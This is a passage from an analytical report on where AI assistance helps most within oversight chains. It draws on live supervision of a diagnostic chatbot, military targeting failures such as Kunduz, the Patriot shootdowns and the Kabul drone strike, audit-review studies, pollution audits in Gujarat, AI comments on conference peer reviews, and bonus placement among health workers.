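A supervisor can avoid relying on a summary by watching the interview as it happens. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this with 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston. Before an urgent care appointment, each patient discussed their symptoms with AMIE, which this time also suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched each conversation through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed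 by the AI or asked to stop, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up about three of them. In one, the supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Only a supervisor in contact with the patient could have settled the first issue immediately.

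The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is reassuring but compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where the risks may be greater. The study has no control group and didn't separately count dangerous moments, so it can't show how many of them the supervisors would have noticed.

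AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Other doctors, who didn't know which were AMIE's, rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, though they found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. But the clinicians could examine the patients, and many had read AMIE's transcript beforehand, so their opinions weren't independent of AMIE's.

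| | g-AMIE study | Live study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors in 60 invented cases | 100 real patients |
| What the supervisor worked from | Note, transcript and draft message | The conversation itself |
| Could the supervisor question the patient? | No, only request another consultation | Yes |
| Supervisor's time | About 40% less than a full consultation | The whole conversation |

Live supervision takes up a doctor for the whole conversation, and the patient still needs an appointment afterwards. It makes sense for testing a new system, but a clinic short of doctors couldn't run it for long. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan Health, where a general practitioner has to rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This lets the doctor reach the patient when needed, but the number of conversations still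 depends on how many doctors are free.

In Boston, the appointment was a second safeguard, since the clinician could ask the patient about anything AMIE had missed. This mattered because in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the summary or the transcript before the appointment.

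## Military chains of command: help for the crew or for headquarters

A commander who approves an air strike relies on other people's accounts, as a supervising doctor does. A doctor with doubts can ask to see the patient again, but the commander may have only minutes to decide and can't undo the strike. The evidence on where a tool would have helped comes mainly from official investigations of attacks that went wrong. Two survey experiments also show how individuals respond to advice from a machine. No known study has compared giving the same tool to crews with giving it to headquarters, so any conclusion about where to put it involves some guesswork.

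### Who proposes a strike and who approves it

When ground troops need an air strike, a controller on the ground gives the aircrew a description of the target and its coordinates. The crew finds the target with the aircraft's sensors, and the ground commander decides whether to attack. A headquarters further away can check the location and intervene. The crew is the worker, and the ground commander and headquarters are reviewers.

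In missile defence, software classifies each object on the radar, and the crew has at most a few minutes to review the classification. In a drone strike, analysts may watch the suspect for hours before their commander decides whether to fire. Investigators may later audit any of these attacks.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. The crew believed they were attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the charity that ran the hospital, later put the number at 42. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF had given American officials the right coordinates, and the military had entered them in its no-strike list, a database of protected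 sites. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.)

The aircraft's targeting system had at first led the crew to a field, so they chose the largest building nearby, based on the controller's description. The system later corrected itself and showed the real target, but the crew stayed with the hospital, as General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*. Each level had part of the information:

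| Level | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander | Information from Afghan partners | A way to tell the hospital from the target |
| Aircrew | A view of the building and a description of the target | Ready access to the no-strike list |
| Headquarters at Bagram | The no-strike list and, one minute before the crew fired, the hospital's coordinates | Anyone who noticed that the two matched |

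Software without AI can compare coordinates with a list in a fraction of a second. But an alert at headquarters would have left staff less than a minute to reach the crew, and the response to a later phone call suggests they would have been too slow. An officer at Bagram took the call from MSF at 2:20 a.m., 12 minutes after the firing began. The warning took another 17 minutes to reach the crew, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Human error led to strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital, general says*.

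An alert on the aircraft could have appeared as soon as the crew aimed at the hospital. The military chose this remedy, announcing when it released the investigation that aircraft now carry the no-strike list, so that crews depend less on communications after take-off (CENTCOM, 2016). The Kunduz crew had already disregarded one correct reading from their own equipment, and might have disregarded an alert too. But a warning that the building is a hospital is harder to dismiss than a grid reference that doesn't match what the crew sees.

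Headquarters, unlike the crew, needed help finding out who was firing. MSF could telephone officials but not the aircraft, and the people it reached didn't know at first. More than half of the firing came after the call to Bagram. A display that matched each aircraft's target with nearby protected sites could have shown the officer which crew to contact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a unit mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the two shootdowns at 18% of Patriot's engagements. This fits the other published counts, which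 suggest that Patriot also shot down nine Iraqi missiles.

The software had classified friendly aircraft as threats, and the crews were poorly prepared to question it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system, MIT Technology Review reports. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills crews needed to track everything else in the air.

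The Board wanted crews to play a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. That could be dangerous if it only made them slower to fire. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of the Iraqi missiles at three to seven minutes. The slides also estimate that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while mistakenly firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On those figures, even a 1% chance that an object is a missile heading for a crowded base could justify firing.

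The crews therefore needed better information more than extra caution. The Board also found that the military couldn't combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A tool that combined them could have shown the crew that a "missile" was in the same place as a known friendly flight. A second AI system using the same radar track would have been more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Headquarters might have had more information, but asking it for permission would have taken much of the available time. It would have helped more by sending its data to the crew automatically.

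Crews can also reject a correct classification. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Telling crews in general to overrule the machine more often might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but it would not have saved the airliner.

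### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after the Islamic State attacked Kabul airport, an American team followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirms that the strike killed ten civilians. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who were directly involved.

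Said found that the team had been too quick to interpret what they saw as confirmation of their intelligence. Ahmadi's boss handed him a laptop bag, which seemed to match reports about the airport attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how analysts mistook the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives. Each observation had an innocent explanation, but together they seemed to confirm the threat. This confirmation bias didn't depend on trusting a machine.

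JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that Said recommended that the military guard against confirmation bias, share information better within the strike cell (the team that tracks and attacks a target), and review how it checks for civilians. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed adding a "red team" whose job is to question the others' conclusions, according to Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

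An AI tool could take on part of that role. It might list innocent explanations for each observation, or estimate how many other cars in Kabul would have looked equally suspicious that day. It would do this better from the video than from the analysts' summary, which already contained their interpretation. But the evidence that such challenges work is weak. In two of the experiments on AI critiques, showing people arguments for both sides didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. A human red team with the authority to delay the strike might have more effect, though Said's proposal was an untested recommendation.

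AI could also watch for civilians. Said found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. An alert would have been most useful to the people watching the video and controlling the weapon, because a headquarters outside the strike cell would have had only two minutes to understand it, decide and reply.

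These investigations covered only attacks that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often the same tools would have delayed a justified strike or let a real missile through. Investigators also knew the outcome, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

### Who follows a machine's advice?

The Patriot crews' mistakes came partly from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence should overrule it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how this bias varies with people's knowledge and experience of AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or to an enemy.

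After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested and trained.

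People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

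Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more also recognise its limits. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, and they are especially uncertain for the highest knowledge scores because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias, because the advice could be right. The study made it right in about half of the rounds, however well tested the adviser was said to be. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since the average score in five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, little better than guessing.

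The share of changes that corrected a mistake shows more directly whether people used the advice well. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. So some training in AI might help operators tell good advice from bad, but people with more AI background may differ in other ways too.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

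They didn't seem any more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups kept their original answer despite correct advice in about 44% to 45% of these rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as distrust of the algorithm. But the published totals suggest that this figure includes rounds where the person was already right and the AI agreed, so it probably greatly overstates the distrust.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and the public had less exposure to AI tools in 2022. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and nobody in either experiment faced real danger.

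The main limitation in choosing between crew and headquarters is that every participant worked alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers could cause errors by ordering staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, even if no operator is biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Those tests could also show whether a second person with the same tool catches the first one's mistakes.

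### What the rules require

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Under the main rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (last revised in 2023), developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

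The directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate in each case. A crew supervising a missile battery in automatic mode can comply with it, so it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. It also deals with weapons, whereas a headquarters may use separate software to recommend targets. An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals more directly with the user. It calls on states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

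Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 directive as American policy in May 2026, but the rules are under pressure. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A Senate panel approved its own rules soon afterwards (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. On 2 December, Vincent reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

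### Faster targeting at headquarters

Headquarters already use AI to find targets and speed up decisions. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from different sources and uses image recognition to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

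These reports cover speed and staffing but don't show how many errors anyone caught. A tool that proposes targets faster also gives commanders more proposals to check. The number of mistaken approvals can then rise even if their share falls, as at an agency flooded with applications. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice that a proposed target is on the no-strike list.

Headquarters could use some of the time it saves to check targets. Software could compare every proposed target with the no-strike list, and staff who hadn't helped choose the target could look for innocent explanations. But if commanders use all the saved time to strike more targets, they will have no more time for each decision than before. In Kabul, Said found that the team hadn't had enough time to reach sound conclusions, even after watching the car for eight hours.

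### The civilian harm reforms

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that addressed some of these problems. It called for closer analysis of the risks before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It also lowered the level of command that has to authorise lethal force. When more junior commanders can approve a strike, a warning that appears only at a senior headquarters may reach them too late or not at all.

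Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, and the reaction to civilian deaths may lead to its partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025. That count excludes deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

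A small part of the programme survives, and it is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which are auditor-level work. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records while developing the assistant. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff can't investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

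The assistant may help nine people get through more cases, but only cases they are allowed to investigate. Without the old records, they will also find it harder to spot a mistake that recurs across many strikes. That matters to crews and headquarters too, because investigations of earlier strikes led to both the decision to put the no-strike list on aircraft and the proposal for a red team.

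## Choosing which cases to check, and auditing the checkers

Nine people can't investigate every strike that may have killed civilians, so someone has to choose which ones they look at. Most overseers have a milder form of this problem. If a reviewer has a hundred files and time for twenty, a tool can help her by picking the twenty most worth checking and by showing her where to look in each. A simulation of errors in American food benefits gives rough figures for both kinds of help.

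### Risk scores and flags

Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of deciding what reviewers check before a state pays out food benefits:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, using facts such as household size, income and housing costs. Reviewers start with the riskiest case and search the parts that have caused the most costly errors in the past, such as earnings or rent.
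- **AI flags.** An AI system reads every file and names specific discrepancies for a reviewer to check.
- **Both together.** Reviewers check the AI's flags first, in order of risk, and then search the riskiest cases that have no flags.

The risk model exists. Chohlas-Wood trained it on state auditors' findings from fiscal 2022 and 2023, then used it to rank cases from 2024. The AI system doesn't exist, and no AI read any files. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded, kept those likely to leave a trace in the file, dropped a fifth of these at random and added some false flags. The main assumptions were:

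| | Searching part of a case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Share of traceable errors the AI flags | – | 80% |
| Share of flags that are real | – | 80% |

The simulated AI never flags income that nobody reported, because this usually leaves no trace in the file.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started with an error rate of at least 6%, the level at which states must pay part of the benefits. Using both tools brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where risk scores alone were also enough, using them typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as using both tools.

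Results from two states show why flags and risk scores work well together. In California, flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while risk scores alone took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags while the rate was still above 6%, because too many errors left no trace. They had to search cases without flags to lower it further.

Much of the sevenfold difference follows directly from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which 9.6 are real on average, and correct 7.7 errors. In the same hour she can search six parts of cases, and would put only three of them right even if all six contained errors. The multiple changes a good deal with the assumptions:

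| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of using both |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes, not 5 | 4.2 |
| Searching part of a case takes 5 minutes, not 10 | 3.5 |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 2.8 |
| Scores reveal exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 |

The last row separates the two kinds of help. Even reviewers who knew which cases contained errors would take three times as long if they had to find each error themselves.

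But ten minutes may be too long for a search. In the state where experienced staff checked income in under five minutes, that time covered two parts of a case, earned and unearned income. Halving the search time halved the multiple, so at that state's pace the multiple might be a little under two. A quick search may also miss more errors, which would raise the multiple again.

The simulation probably also overstates how well searches by people work. In it, a successful search corrects every error in that part of the case, including unreported income. To find that income, a reviewer would have to phone the applicant or get wage records from another source, which might take more than ten minutes. If reviewers couldn't find it in time, fewer states would get below 6% using risk scores, with or without flags.

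Chohlas-Wood varied how many errors the AI finds, but always assumed that four in five flags were real. If only one in five were real, an hour of checking flags would correct 1.9 errors instead of 7.7. A state should therefore measure what share of flags are false on its own files before buying such a tool. It should also measure whether the extra checks delay payments or lead staff to ask applicants for more documents, since the simulation covers neither.

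Washington, D.C. was the only jurisdiction where using both tools didn't bring payment errors below 6%. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its errors by value but eliminated 55%, partly because reviewers checked only the flags in a flagged case, not the rest of the case. When Chohlas-Wood had reviewers also search the other parts of risky flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, but most needed more staff time.

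Risk scores also depend on auditors continuing to check cases at random. Auditors had examined a random sample of all households, which let the model learn which ones tend to have errors. If a state audited only high-scoring cases, it would stop finding errors in the low-scoring ones, and the model could keep missing them for years.

### What each rank of auditor catches

Auditors make mistakes too, and accounting firms check for them in layers. Junior auditors, called staff auditors, test a company's accounts and record what they did in workpapers. A senior auditor reviews the workpapers, and a manager may review them again.

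Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, had staff and senior auditors review a made-up set of workpapers. Seniors were better at finding conceptual errors, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, while staff auditors were better at finding mechanical errors, such as a wrong total. Ramsay (1994) had found similar differences between seniors and managers. The two studies suggest that auditors look more for conceptual errors and less for mechanical ones as they are promoted.

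When Harding and Trotman combined people's reviews, a staff auditor and a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. One would expect this if people of the same rank tend to miss the same errors. A firm that can have work reviewed twice may therefore do better to use reviewers of different ranks than to give both reviews to its most experienced people.

Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested whether each rank should look only for the errors it finds best. Half of the 39 seniors and 35 managers looked for everything, while in the other half seniors concentrated on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. Seniors and managers together were more effective than either rank alone, but the specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. The specialised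 reviewers also took longer, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*.

That is a warning for firms that plan to leave mechanical errors to AI and have people look only for conceptual ones, because reviewers may need to work through the details to notice that a conclusion is wrong. The warning is tentative, since the reviewers came from one firm, worked on hypothetical papers and had no AI.

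A firm also cannot rely on its reviewers to know when they need help. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) found in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* that staff and senior auditors were equally overconfident in their judgments about errors. A rule that sends work for a second review only when the first reviewer feels unsure would therefore let too many errors through.

### AI in audit firms

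The best-known study of AI in auditing, *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process* (Fedyk and colleagues, 2022), used the CVs of more than 310,000 employees to estimate how many AI specialists worked at each of 36 American audit firms between 2010 and 2019. It then compared changes in those numbers with restatements by the firms' clients, which are corrections to accounts that auditors had already approved. A restatement usually means that the audit missed an error.

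About 14% of the accounts in the sample later needed restating. When a firm's share of AI specialists had grown by one standard deviation more over the previous three years, the chance of a restatement was five percentage points lower. (The paper's text calls this a 5% reduction, but the regression table shows percentage points, so the relative reduction is about a third.)

That difference is surprisingly large, because one standard deviation was only about seven AI specialists per 10,000 employees. A few specialists can build a tool that thousands of auditors use, but firms that hired them may also have improved in other ways. The four largest firms carried out 80% of the audits in the analysis, so the result depends heavily on differences between a few firms. Restatements also include only errors someone eventually found.

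The study comes unusually close to comparing AI help for the worker with AI help for the overseer. A company's own staff prepare the accounts, and the audit firm checks them. Fedyk and colleagues found that AI specialists at the audit firm were associated with fewer restatements, while AI specialists at the client made almost no difference. But the client's specialists probably don't work on accounts. A retailer's, for example, probably work on prices or deliveries. Audit partners interviewed for the study said that clients almost never invested in AI for audit purposes. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if the client's accountants had an AI tool for finding their own mistakes.

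Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, compared 648 local audit offices before and after they hired AI specialists. Offices with specialists were more accurate in warning that a client might not survive and in judging whether the client's internal checks on its accounts worked. Their clients also had fewer serious restatements.

Fedyk and colleagues found that firms that hired more AI specialists later had fewer junior accountants, but Law and Shen found that offices with AI specialists employed 4.3% more auditors, mainly at junior and middle levels. Law and Shen also reran Fedyk and colleagues' analysis and found that its result on jobs depended on which firm characteristics they adjusted for. A firm that cuts junior posts could lose the people who were best at finding mechanical errors, so it would need to know that its software catches those errors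 instead.

Both studies use data from before 2020, when AI in auditing mostly meant software that looked for unusual patterns. They don't show how well today's language models audit accounts.

### Testing every transaction

Law and Shen note that AI lets auditors analyse all of a client's transactions instead of a sample. Coverage then no longer limits what an audit can catch, as it did in the formula for escaped errors, and even mediocre software can be useful. Suppose again that 40 errors remain in 1,000 cases. An auditor who opens 50 cases at random and catches 90% of the errors in them finds 1.8 on average. Software that reads all 1,000 cases and flags 40% of the errors and 5% of the sound cases raises 64 flags, 16 of them real errors. By opening the 64 flagged cases, 14 more than before, the same auditor finds about 14 errors.

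The other 24 errors are in files that no auditor opens. A random sample misses different errors each time, but a software test may miss the same kind every year. Anyone who learns how the test works can also avoid it, for example by splitting a large payment into smaller ones if the test flags only large payments. The number of flags doesn't show how many errors the software missed. To estimate that, auditors need to keep opening some unflagged files at random.

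Software can test every record and still miss events that nobody recorded. It can match each invoice to a payment, for example, but it can't find an unrecorded cash sale, so someone may still have to count the stock or visit the shop.

### When auditors have a reason to look away

More coverage helps only if auditors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the most polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. An auditor measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose a client.

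Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to audits with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
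- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Towards the end of the two years, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The old audits turned out to be largely fiction. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had favoured numbers just below the limit:

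| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Audits can therefore prevent errors as well as find them, if the people being audited expect an honest report and a penalty.

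Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so an AI tool that made measuring easier would probably have changed little. The price of an ordinary audit was often too low to cover the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. Repeat checks give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories can still hire whoever is most lenient, and higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from offering a bribe.

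AI could help a regulator choose which readings to repeat, since software can easily spot an auditor whose numbers cluster just below the limit. But some repeat checks should stay random, or auditors might learn to invent more varied numbers. Someone still has to go to the factory and measure again to prove that a reading is false.

### AI comments on peer reviews

AI can also comment directly on a reviewer's work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned each about four reviewers. Authors at such conferences often complain that reviews are short and vague. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reviews to receive comments from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

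About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It then suggested improvements, which only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. Reviewers were free to ignore the suggestions, which cost about 50 cents a review to generate. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for one version of Llama, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version.

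Thakkar and colleagues describe the trial as covering more than 20,000 reviews, but only 18,946 received comments. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough, and in 829 cases the comments failed automated quality tests. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews and the rest changed nothing of substance. In the control group, 9.4% revised theirs, so the comments led roughly one reviewer in six to make a revision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

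Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from reviewers who followed more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows that following the advice usually improved a review, not that 89% of all revisions were improvements. Across all reviewers selected to receive comments, including those who ignored them, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

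The trial didn't measure whether reviewers caught more flaws in the papers. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings either, because it could do so only when the mistake was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it. Most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. Specific reviews are useful to authors, who wrote replies about 6% longer to reviewers selected to receive the system's comments, but a specific criticism can still be mistaken.

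The comments also didn't noticeably change which papers the conference accepted. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for comments and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown which decisions were better.

The colleges in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can measure a paper's quality that way. Conferences can at least test whether their reviewers agree. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, where two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. A conference could repeat that experiment with AI comments for both committees to see whether they disagree less. If they do, it would also need to check why, because following the same AI could make the committees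 agree more often without making their decisions more accurate.

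## The same resource placed at different levels

The clearest test of where an AI tool does the most good would be to give it to workers in some teams and to their overseers in others. Few studies come close. Meta showed reviewers its suggested fixes in one trial and hid them in the next, and the Danish simulation replaced either reader of a mammogram with the same AI system. Economists have run a fuller version of this experiment with bonuses instead of AI tools, and AI researchers have varied the positions of strong and weak models in chains without people.

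### Which problems go up the chain

One economic theory of hierarchy starts from the scarcity of experts' time. In a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers solve the problems within their knowledge and can pass the rest to someone who knows more, but answering takes up that person's time. The best arrangement is for less knowledgeable people to do the routine work and for experts to handle only the exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, describing his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

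Suppose each worker passes two problems a day to a supervisor, who spends 30 minutes on each. In an eight-hour day, the supervisor can support eight workers. An AI tool that let workers solve half of those problems themselves would raise the number to 16, and so would a tool that let the supervisor answer in half the time. In practice, the workers' tool would probably remove the easier problems, and the rest might take longer than 30 minutes each.

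The two tools also differ in who makes the decisions. The first lets workers settle more problems themselves. The second makes it easier to ask for help, so workers may send their superiors problems that they used to settle themselves. Economists, including Bloom and colleagues in a 2014 paper, have studied how such changes in technology affect the way firms are organised.

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model in two forms, one that can only advise people and one that can also do the work itself. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their jobs. AI that can work alone mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can hand it routine tasks. Total output is higher with AI that can work alone.

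The model also predicts that if the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best experts will switch to supporting the AI's work, leaving the least knowledgeable people with weaker advisers. Similarly, a hospital that had its best consultants supervise AI-drafted reports could leave its trainees with less expert supervisors.

But the theory assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem and can ask for help. It leaves out much of a reviewer's job, which is to catch mistakes that workers haven't noticed, such as a wage that a caseworker has mistyped. The auditors in the calibration study were also overconfident about their own judgments. The theory is therefore a better guide to where to put AI that answers questions than to where to put AI that looks for unnoticed mistakes.

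### One bonus, three ways to pay it

Sierra Leone has about 15,000 part-time community health workers, who visit pregnant women and families with young children. Most had no health care experience before they joined, and they typically have another job, such as farming or shopkeeping. Each supervisor trains and advises about eight of them. The supervisor also joins some visits to give feedback, which helps villagers trust a health worker they know as a farmer.

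In *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (2022), Deserranno, Caria and colleagues randomly divided 372 health units into four groups. Each unit had one supervisor, and together the units had 2,970 workers. From May 2018 to August 2019, three of the groups could earn a bonus of 2,000 leones (about $0.25) for every home visit that a worker reported by text message. The bonus went to the worker in one group, to the supervisor in another, and half to each in the third. The fourth group had no bonus.

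The researchers then asked a sample of households how many visits they had received in about six months, so that the results didn't depend on what workers reported:

| Who received the bonus | Visits per household | Share of visits reported | Monthly bonus cost per worker, in leones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | 23% | – |
| Worker only | 7.4 | 90% | 52,000 |
| Supervisor only | 7.5 | 41% | 22,000 |
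| Half each | 8.7 | 51% | 38,000 |

The paper's headline figure is that the split did 61% better than either one-sided bonus. The 61% compares gains over the group without a bonus, which were about 3.4 visits per household with the split and 2.1 with either one-sided bonus. Total visits were about 17% higher with the split than with either one-sided bonus.

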